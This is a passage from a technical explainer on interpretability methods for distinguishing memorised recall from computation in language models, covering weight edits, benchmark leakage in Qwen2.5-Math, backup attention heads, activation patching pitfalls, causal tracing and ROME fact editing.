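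The edit also did some general damage. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 on ordinary documents. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model forgets a given list of passages. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, yet the TriviaQA score fell only to 76.6 and the GSM8K score to 61.0. So the curvature edit's larger losses on facts and arithmetic come from what it removes, not from general damage of that size.

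It is less clear that the edit removes recall as such. Accuracy on the most common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, lost 78% of their baseline accuracy. A model has to recall both kinds of fact, so the edit seems to remove whatever the model uses for only a few texts and to leave recall of well-known facts largely intact.

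### Is arithmetic remembered or just delicate?

The large fall in arithmetic accuracy suggests that the model looks up its sums. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, compares the result with people's reliance on multiplication tables and proposes that a sum such as 30 + 60 uses parts of the model that also serve memorized text. Activations in the edited layers offer some support, since two-digit sums and memorized passages both activated the flat directions more strongly, relative to the top ones, than ordinary text did.

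Merullo and colleagues are more cautious in the paper itself. They say that the model may have memorized the sums, or that exact calculation may need narrowly used directions. A mechanism for carrying digits would compute its answers, but few sentences on the web need one, so its directions would have low average curvature and the edit would remove them. Low curvature therefore can't show whether rarely used directions compute answers or store them.

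Small errors also matter more in arithmetic than in logic. In one GSM8K problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly multiplied 4 by 20 and 2 by 80, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. A missing entry in a stored table or a slightly distorted calculation could cause this error, and either would make the final answer wrong.

Merullo and colleagues give an example of logic improving after the edit. The task is to evaluate "False or not (True) and False", which is False. The original model answers True. The edited model groups the terms wrongly and evaluates "False or not (True)" as True, but the two errors cancel out and it correctly answers False. With only two possible answers, a damaged model can be right by luck, so the 106% for Boolean expressions is weaker evidence of intact reasoning than it looks.

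The other benchmark scores fit the idea that exact quantities are the weak point. The score for counting objects in a list fell from 62.4 to 39.6, and the score for judging whether directions lead back to the start fell from 70.8 to 62.4. The score for tracking three objects as people swap them rose slightly, from 34.8 to 37.2. A 7-billion-parameter model seems unlikely to have memorized the total for every shopping list, though it could be adding up the items from stored small sums.

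Two further experiments would help separate the explanations. One would make random changes of the same size to the same matrices, to show whether arithmetic is unusually sensitive to any disturbance. The other would compare common sums with rare ones of equal difficulty, to show whether the edit affects sums as it affects facts, sparing the familiar ones. The published results show that the flat directions matter for arithmetic in this model, but the collapse alone doesn't show that they store answers. We also can't settle the question by deleting one sum at a time, because the edit is too imprecise. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026), which studies related edits, says that they don't allow fine-grained deletion.

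### Memorized benchmark answers in Qwen2.5-Math

An experimenter can also remove the effect of a stretch of training on a layer by restoring the layer's earlier weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math improved on standard benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) used weight restoration to study this result in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They argue that training with these rewards switches the model to retrieving answers it had memorized.

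Part of their evidence comes from giving the model the beginning of a problem and testing whether it can complete the rest. Wu and colleagues had used this test to show that Qwen2.5-Math knew the MATH-500 benchmark. On questions that the model answered correctly only after the training, the trained model was better at completing both the problem and the answer. It did not clearly improve in this way on LiveMathBench, a benchmark without leaked questions.

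As training with wrong rewards went on, Qwen2.5-Math's perplexity rose on the full text of MATH-500 problems but fell on their answers, meaning that it predicted the text less well and the answers better. On LiveMathBench, perplexity stayed high for both. For Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 7B, which showed no sign of having memorized the problems, both measures got worse. Better reasoning could also improve answer prediction, but it doesn't easily explain why the improvement appeared only on the leaked benchmark.

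Yan and colleagues assign the retrieval to the MLPs in layers 18 to 20, which they call the "functional anchor", and say that layers 21 and 22 adapt the activations to its signal. They tested this by restoring the untrained weights in one group of layers or in all but one. The table gives accuracy on the questions they counted as leaked, those that went from wrong to right:

| Model | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
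|---|---|---|
| After training | 98% | 88% |
| Old weights in layers 18–20 | 86% | 72% |
| Old weights in layers 21–22 | 92% | 78% |
| New weights only in layers 18–20 | – | 42% |
| New weights only in layers 21–22 | 80% | 32% |
| New weights only in layers 18–22 | – | 46% |
| Before training | 78% | 50% |

Accuracy on LiveMathBench, the clean benchmark, stayed at 70% in every condition. Restoring layers 18 to 20 lowered scores only on the leaked benchmarks, as expected if the model was recalling those answers from memory.

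The results do not fit this account neatly. The untrained model scores 78% on MATH-500 questions that by definition it had got wrong, so its answers to them must vary between attempts or test settings. Restoring the old weights in layers 18 to 20 removes 12 of the 20 points that training added on those questions, and 16 of the 38 on MinervaMath. When only layers 18 to 22 keep the new weights, the model scores 46% on MinervaMath, below its 50% before training, though much of the gain should remain if these layers are the core of the mechanism. Either the gain depends heavily on other layers, or the mixture of old and new weights works badly.

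On MATH-500 and MinervaMath, the resets hardly affected accuracy on questions the model had always answered correctly. On LiveMathBench, the clean benchmark, those questions were more sensitive to the resets than the ones that had gone from wrong to right, and the stable 70% apparently belongs to the second group. Yan and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two groups of questions. Still, these layers can matter for answers that nobody suspects the model of having memorized.

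A later intervention halves the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19, but only when a probe flags the prompt as likely to be leaked. The probe flagged 79 of 128 wrong-to-right questions from MATH-500, and accuracy on the 128 fell from 100% to 85.2%. The 19 lost answers are good evidence that the neurons contribute to some of the gains, though the other 109 answers stayed correct. The probe flagged none of 100 questions from LiveMathBench, so the intervention never ran there and accuracy could not change.

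Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, dispute the larger claim that memorized answers explain why meaningless rewards help. They trained OLMo-2 7B with random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, whose answers can't have leaked, and some runs still improved greatly. They also compared a version of the model from the end of its main training with one from shortly after it began training on a mixture with more task-focused text. Given the same solutions and the same random rewards, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With another set of solutions, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7.

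Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. With the instruction to solve a maths problem still in the prompt, a model that started at 20.5% reached as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. They conclude that the model already had abilities it wasn't fully using, and that training could bring them out with only a cue about the kind of task. They call what a model can attain through such training its "reachability".

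The gains from random rewards are erratic. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Even occasional large gains on fresh problems show that improvement under random rewards isn't by itself a sign of memorized answers. But there is more direct evidence that Qwen2.5-Math can complete MATH-500 problems from memory, so its gains on that benchmark may well combine retrieved answers with better use of skills it already had. Yan and colleagues' resets don't measure how much each contributes.

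### When other parts make up the loss

An ablation can also have too little effect. Wang and colleagues traced the name "Mary" in their task to three attention heads, the units within an attention layer that move information in parallel. These "name movers" copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 5%, because eight "backup name mover" heads took over the copying.

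They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about Honus Wagner's sport, and removed each layer's contribution by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. When they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the most likely word also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up about 70% of the drop in the answer's score.

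Redundancy is a serious problem for experiments that remove parts of a model to tell recall from computation. Suppose a model can get from Lyon to Paris either by a stored link or by a route through France, and normally uses the stored link. An experimenter who removes the link may still get "Paris" by the other route, and wrongly conclude that the model had computed the answer all along. The same problem arises when experimenters knock out the neurons that seem to hold a single fact.

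One remedy is to remove parts together. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small and found that removing the three name movers reduced the model's margin for the right name, originally 2.57, by 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. To find unknown backups, their method measures the effect of removing each head before and after removing the main heads, and identifies a head as a backup if its effect grows. The method scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

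Ahmad and colleagues doubt that a backup switches on at all. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer and another always subtracts 40% of whatever the first part adds, for a total of 6. Removing the first part leaves the second with nothing to subtract, so the total falls by 6 instead of 10. The second part has followed the same rule throughout, although the smaller drop makes it look like a backup that added 4 points. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

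To test this, they turned the signal down gradually, using their dose scale, in four models that judged statements true or false. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then jump, whereas a counterweight should respond linearly. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. These proportions may not hold for a whole network, because they had picked components whose weights favoured words for truth or falsehood. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. Under either explanation, an experimenter could wrongly take a small drop to mean that the part was unimportant.

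### When the damage comes from the replacement

The opposite error is to attribute damage to the loss of a part when the replacement caused it. When Yan and colleagues put random weights in layers 18 to 20 of Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell to 34%, far below the 78% the model scored before the training. The random weights therefore did much more than remove what the training had added. The later layers were receiving activations unlike any they had received in training, and almost any skill might fail as a result. Restoring the old weights is a fairer test because the model had once worked with them.

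Resampling reduces the problem because each replacement value occurs naturally on some prompt. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also mentions a method that searches for the replacement that distorts the model least. But the later layers can still receive a combination of activations that no real prompt produces, such as one layer's output from the Osaka question and everything else from the Lyon question. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that several standard tests create such unnatural activations on purpose.

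It helps to compare an ablation with another that disturbs the model equally. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal damaged the task and changed the output. Removing these sets did not expose the known backup heads. The detection score was 0.40, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.94 when the name movers were removed.

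## Swapping activations to find which values are used

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. Unlike most ablations, it lets us predict which wrong answer the model should give. Suppose a model names the capital of the country containing Lyon by first identifying the country as France. Replacing the activation that represents France with one that represents Japan should then make it answer "Tokyo". Random damage would rarely produce that answer, so seeing it is better evidence that the model uses the replaced value than a fall in accuracy would be.

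### Three runs and one number

Take the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of Lyon is located is". To test whether the residual stream at "Lyon" after layer 12 carries what the model needs, an experimenter runs the model three times:

1. In the donor run, which many papers call the source run, the model processes the same prompt about Osaka. The experimenter saves the activation at "Osaka" after layer 12.
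2. In the base run, the model processes the Lyon prompt undisturbed.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Lyon prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation at "Lyon" after layer 12 with the saved one. The later layers continue from there.

Repeating the third run for other layers and tokens gives a map of where the swap matters.

The choice of donor prompt limits what a swap can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from a prompt about the Louvre finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian translation finds the parts that deal with the language. Swapping between the Lyon and Osaka prompts can't find the parts that handle the word "capital", because that word is the same in both.

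To measure the effect, experimenters usually compare logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. Let D be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo". The clean run is the one whose answer the experimenter wants to restore, here Lyon, and the corrupted run is the other one. Then

normalized effect = (patched D − corrupted D) / (clean D − corrupted D)

Suppose D is 6 for Lyon and −4 for Osaka, and putting Lyon's activation into the Osaka run raises D to 3.5. The normalized effect is (3.5 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch restores three quarters of the difference. A value of 0 means the patch did not change D, and values below 0 or above 1 are possible. The answer changes to "Paris" when D passes 0, which here happens at a normalized effect of 0.4. A patch whose effect is always 0.35 would therefore change no answers, and its effect would not show up in a study that counts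 only changed answers.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, a patch that merely damages the model will also raise the logit difference, D, because the corrupted run strongly favours "Tokyo" and the damage lowers that logit. Checking the "Paris" logit separately exposes this. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that choices such as the metric can change a study's conclusions. It recommends corrupting the prompt by replacing words, such as Lyon with Osaka, rather than by adding random noise, as was originally done in causal tracing, a method for finding stored facts.

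### Restoring and corrupting

Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two tests are not symmetric.

Suppose a late layer writes "Paris" only if it receives "France" from one part of the model and "capital" from another, and the corrupted prompt asks for the currency of Osaka's country. Restoring either value alone doesn't bring back "Paris", because the late layer still lacks the other. Corrupting either part of the clean run does break the answer, so in this case only corrupting identifies the two parts.

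Corrupting can also miss parts, for the same reason that ablations can. If a stored link from Lyon to Paris and a route through France are each enough to produce the answer, corrupting only one of them leaves the answer intact. Restoring avoids this problem because restoring either one alone brings the answer back.

Restoring an activation can also miss earlier steps the model needs, because the activation already contains the results of every layer below it. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the pair into "Prize". Restoring only the neuron brings the answer back, even though the model also needs the head and both words. If restoring an activation in a late layer brings the answer back, the answer passed through that point, but the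 model may have formed it much earlier.

When both prompts are proper questions, a single patched run can test both necessity and sufficiency. If replacing Lyon's activation with Osaka's stops the model from answering "Paris", the original activation was necessary for that answer. If the model answers "Tokyo", Osaka's activation was also sufficient to produce that answer when everything else came from the Lyon prompt. The experiments on the capital question count only the second outcome.

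### Swapping part of an activation

An activation at "Lyon" contains much more than the country, such as the name itself and the fact that it is a city. To swap only the country, an experimenter needs a subspace, a set of directions in the activations, that carries it. For a single direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h + (v·h_donor − v·h)v

and a subspace with several perpendicular directions adds one such term for each. The patched activation then matches the donor along those directions and the original along all others.

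In the earlier example with two-number activations, Lille was (6, 3), Osaka was (1, 2), and the direction that separated France from Japan was (3, −1), which has to be scaled to length 1. Replacing Lille's value along this direction with Osaka's gives (1.8, 4.4). The country score, three times the first number minus the second, falls from Lille's 15 to Osaka's 1. The first number plus three times the second stays at Lille's 15, whereas Osaka's is 7. If this second combination encoded the city's name, the model would now have Lille's name with Osaka's country.

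### The capital question in Qwen2.5-7B

Merin ran both kinds of swap on 1,038 cities in 25 countries. The prompt was the one above, after three worked examples, and Qwen2.5-7B knew the country of every city and answered the two-step question correctly. The table gives the whole-state results layer by layer, for the city's token (the last token of its name) and the prompt's last token. The answer follows a swap when it becomes the other country's capital:

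| After layer | Country readable at the city's token | Answer follows a swap there | Country readable at the prompt's last token | Answer follows a swap there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.25 | 0.00–0.05 |
| 8 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.81 | 0.00–0.05 |
| 12 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.00–0.05 |
| 16 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.00–0.05 |
| 20 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.58 | 0.92–1.00 | 0.00–0.05 |
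| 24 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.00 | 0.92–1.00 | 1.00 |

At layer 24 the country is still readable at the city's token, but the answer no longer depends on anything there. By then the last token has the information that determines the answer. Before layer 24, the country is readable at that token but unused.

The whole-state swap can't show that the model uses the country as an intermediate step. It replaces the city's name along with everything else, so a model with a direct link from Osaka to Tokyo would also answer "Tokyo" after the swap. In the row for layer 4, the swap is already fully effective, but the readout finds the country only about half the time. The swap there probably works in many cases by supplying the name "Osaka", from which later layers work out the rest.

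Merin's second experiment swapped only the country. Merin averaged the activations of each country's cities and formed a subspace from the 24 directions spanned by the differences among the 25 averages. A city's name can hint at its country, so Merin removed whatever the embeddings of the name (the vectors the model starts from) could account for, which left 99% of the subspace. Merin then set the activations along these directions to the other city's values after layers 8, 12 and 16, which the paper calls a clamp. The test cities were not used to choose the directions.

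| What Merin replaced, after layers 8, 12 and 16 | City's token | Prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 85% | 0% |
| Country's directions | 79% | 0% |
| Directions explained by the name | 0% | 0% |
| Random directions, same number | 0% | 0% |

Twenty-four directions out of several thousand account for nearly all of a full swap's effect. Swapping them between two cities in the same country changed the answer no more often than swapping random directions. If later layers looked up the capital from the city's name, they would still have found Lyon's name and answered "Paris". The model must therefore rely on something that cities in the same country share.

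The 24 directions could carry either the country or its capital. Each country has one capital, so an average over French cities is also an average over cities whose answer is Paris. The word "capital" comes before the city in the prompt, so the model could already have retrieved "Paris" at the city's token. Merin also inserted the activation of a country's name at the city's token, which produced that country's capital 96–100% of the time in layers 4 to 16. This suggests that later layers can turn a country into its capital, though it doesn't show that they do so for Lyon. A donor prompt about currencies would be a stronger test. If the country directions from "The currency of the country where the city of Osaka is located is" made the Lyon run answer "Tokyo", they would have to carry Japan, since neither a stored "Tokyo" nor a stored "yen" would explain both that answer and the donor run's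 own answer, "yen".

Merin checked the clamp on a value that a network certainly uses. Five small transformers learned to add or subtract two numbers, x and z, look up the result in a shuffled table, and add a third number, w, that came several tokens later. Replacing the directions for the unwritten result of x and z changed the final answer as predicted in all five, 60–98 percentage points more often than replacing random directions. In five control networks, trained on a formula that never needs this result, the clamp detected no use of it. The test shows that a network uses the value, but not whether it computed or recalled it. The numbers run from 0 to 22, so a network could store all 1,058 sums and differences in a table, and the clamp would give the same result.

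The method is less informative when the swap has only a small effect. In the word problems for Ouro-1.4B, clamping the directions for the unwritten a + b changed the last digit of the answer to the partner's in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's directions. The model may use a + b slightly, or the chosen directions may capture it badly. Merin does not determine which explanation is correct.

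### Do models chain facts from memory?

The debate about two-step questions goes back to experiments that swapped activations between layers. In back-patching, which Biran and colleagues used in 2024, the experimenter inserts an activation from a later layer into an earlier one. If "France" appears at too late a layer, moving it to an earlier one gives it another pass through the layers that can turn it into "Paris". Back-patching made models better at multi-step questions, which suggested that the models had computed the intermediate entity too late to use it. Biran and colleagues also located the first step at the tokens of the starting entity, and the results of Merin's swaps are consistent with that. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looks for the attention heads that perform the next step, carrying an already identified intermediate entity into the answer. In Llama 3.1 70B and a Qwen model,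 it reports one pool of such heads that works across languages and separate pools for individual languages.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* uses swaps to follow a network as it moves from recall to computation. The network is an eight-layer transformer trained on made-up facts of the form "entity, relation, entity" and on two-step questions that drew on only some of those facts. It learned all the facts. It first memorized the training questions, reaching near-perfect accuracy on them while failing on new combinations of the same facts. Much later it learned to answer the new combinations too.

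The swap in this study should leave the answer unchanged. In terms of the capital question, the experimenters replaced the "France" that the network had reached from Lyon with the "France" it reached from Nice, and checked whether it still answered "Paris". Early in training the swap often changed the answer, so the network had no common representation of France that its upper layers could use. Later the swap preserved the answer more often, and accuracy on new combinations rose at the same time. Replacing the activation with noise destroyed performance, so the network wasn't simply ignoring that position.

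The network never learned to answer questions whose second fact had not appeared as a second step in training, even though it could answer a question about that fact alone. When it answers a single question such as "capital of France", the lower layers already produce "Paris", and the upper layers only convert it into output. A linear formula could predict the network's final activation from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-step questions. Training on single facts therefore did not teach the upper layers to get from a representation of France to Paris. When the researchers made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four and ran the stack twice, the network answered all types of new combination. This resembles back-patching by hand, since the second pass gives the intermediate entity to layers that can look up the second fact.

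These tiny networks failed completely, while large models partly succeeded in the memory experiments. But size alone doesn't guarantee that a model can combine two facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them three birth years, three statements that each said two people were born in the same year, and a question that required combining one birth year with one statement. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the small advantage in the largest runs. The much larger models in *ImplicitHop* combined two facts from the prompt every time.

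All of this assumes that a model which chains facts finds them in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge that assumption for longer chains. They studied questions of two to four steps in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and kept those where the model answered both the full question and every single fact correctly. They then used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue it. If the model writes "France", the method counts France as decodable from that activation. The table shows the average layer at which entities first became decodable, without the filters that Liu and colleagues also applied:

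| Model | Steps | Questions | First intermediate entity, at the starting entity's token | Last intermediate entity, same token | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.24 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 8.18 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 7.41 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

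On two-step questions, the intermediate entity appears before the final answer, as expected. On Llama 3's four-step questions, the final answer appears before the first intermediate entity, even after the filters are applied. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, at several tokens, and that later attention layers select among them. If so, an early trace of the right answer would be something like a tentative guess.

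The inversion is much clearer in Llama 3 than in GPT-J, whose four-step averages keep the expected order on the few questions available. More importantly, Patchscopes is a kind of probe, although it works by patching, and the capital question shows that a model can leave a readable value unused. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the early information, by inserting activations from a run in which noise had corrupted the starting entity. They found that early information at the last few tokens contributes to the answer, more so in the weaker model and on longer questions. But this swap removes everything that depended on the starting entity, so it can't separate an early guess at the answer from a trace of the starting entity or of an intermediate one.

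For two-step questions, the swaps in Qwen2.5-7B and the absence of an inversion both fit a model that first identifies the country and then uses it to reach the answer. For longer questions, a model quite possibly combines recalling the answer with working it out step by step.

### When a swap creates its own effect

Swapping the activations in a subspace can change a model's answer even if the model never uses that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a small network. It takes a number x, turns it into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The first hidden number is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

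When x = 1, the hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1), and in a donor run with x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), which leaves the third number unchanged, gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had changed the input to 5. This happens because the disconnected number differs between the runs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the dormant number. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries x.

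Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with "Mary" rather than the repeated name "John". For this task, the model relies on whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries this position. DAS trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the output as desired. They applied it to the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and to the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, on average. A value above 100% means the preference reversed.

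| Swap | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, swapping along the learned direction removes nearly half of the preference, but swapping the entire activation slightly strengthens it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminates most of the effect, although this removal should make no difference if the model really uses the direction. Directions that rely on a disconnected part are easy to find because the MLP has 3,072 hidden numbers and writes only 768 to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found one even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects, and the learned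 direction closely resembles the one that the later attention heads respond to.

Researchers disagree about whether the MLP result should be called an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that such effects can still be meaningful. Geiger, who led the work that introduced DAS, co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

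Makelov and colleagues explain why the matter is hard to settle. In the three-number network, the labels depend on the choice of axes. If the axes are rotated, the suspicious direction becomes the one that carries x, and the other two become a disconnected and a dormant direction. One could likewise say that the MLP contains two signals about name position that normally cancel, and that the swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would then have to contain such a pair, and because the effect doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned. The dispute matters less than it may seem for telling recall from computation, because if two signals cancel on every real question, the model's answers don't depend on them, whatever one calls the direction.

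The problem is also more general than the MLP example suggests. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that swapping along a learned direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation that contains it. In one example, the activation is two numbers, the output is their sum, and the donor activation differs from the original by (1, 0). Swapping the whole activation raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) adds about (0.854, 0.354) to the activation, which raises the output by about 1.207. This swap increases the second number even though it was the same in both runs. Swapping the rest of the activation as well would return it to its original value.

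DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards a larger effect. Across six small models, it had a larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested. At one word of a movie review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the whole-state swap had a normalized effect of 0.09 and the learned direction had 0.86. When they trained the direction to match the whole-state effect instead, most of the excess went away. A difference of means, which involves no such training, stayed close to the whole-state effect on nearly all tasks.

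They recommend reporting the effect of every learned direction next to the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. If the whole swap has no effect but the learned direction does, the result is not evidence that the model uses that place. This comparison would expose the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 small, but not the one in the three-number network, which has exactly the same effect as a whole swap. Experimenters therefore also need to remove the disconnected part or choose the directions without looking at the output.

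Merin's country experiment does well by these standards. Its directions come from averages over cities, with no training on the model's answers, so a swap changes the activation only in directions along which real countries differ. The effect at the city's token was 79%, below the 85% for the whole-state swap, and random directions had no effect. At the prompt's last token, the clamp could have failed by activating a dormant direction and changing the answer where the whole-state swap did not, but it changed no answers.

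## Finding where a fact is stored

Merin's swaps showed where in the prompt the answer to the capital question depends on the city. Research on knowledge localization tries to find the layers, neurons or weights that supply a fact. If researchers could identify the weights that link Lyon to France, or Lyon directly to Paris, they might be able to check which link a model used for a given answer.

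### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Their work led to the standard account of recall, which has three stages:

1. Attention gathers the tokens of the subject's name (Beats Music) at its last token, where early and middle MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes.
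2. Attention carries the relation (ownership) to the last token of the prompt.
3. Later attention heads use the relation to extract the one attribute the prompt asks for (Apple) from the subject's token.

To study the first stage, Geva and colleagues converted the activation at the subject's last token into words, the way a model converts its final activation into output. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Blanking ten early MLP layers in a row cut this share by about 88%, while blanking attention layers cut it by less than 30%.

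For the other stages they used attention knockout, which stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a band of layers. Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, and blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35–45%. The rest of the prompt mattered at lower layers than the subject did, so information about the relation apparently reaches the last token before information about the subject.

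In 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one attention layer favoured the model's eventual answer over every other word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Just before an attention layer extracted the answer, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the words readable at the subject's token, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent attribute. In 30.2% of extractions, the weights of at least one attention head linked the subject's name to the answer. So even on the standard account, a fact can be stored partly in the MLPs and partly in the attention layers.

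### Causal tracing

A year earlier, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) had found in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that the subject's last token was important. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise as the corruption. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of such vectors, so the model will probably get the answer wrong. In the restored run, the experimenter keeps the noise but puts back one activation from the clean run, at one layer and token.

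The calculation is then

total effect = P(Seattle) in the clean run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

indirect effect = P(Seattle) in the restored run − P(Seattle) in the corrupted run

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.3, the indirect effect would be 0.299, about a third of the total effect of 0.922. Averaging over many facts gives the average indirect effect of each layer and token.

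Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at the subject's last token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs up to 1.6. When they restored activations in the lowest layers but kept the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, most of the benefit disappeared. The low layers' activations therefore seem to matter mainly as input to the MLPs above them.

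The MLP of a single layer usually contributes little, so experimenters restore several neighbouring layers at once, often five or ten. This makes the traced location rather imprecise.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early-to-middle MLP site in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They found a weaker, more spread-out version in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In Qwen2.5, early attention layers also contributed, though less. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models store factual associations more in attention than in MLPs. The importance of the MLPs may therefore differ between model families.

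### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their site by changing the weights there. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value v = Wk. The key is the MLP's inner activation at the subject's last token. To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the experimenter averages the key k* for "Space Needle" over several texts, searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

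W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

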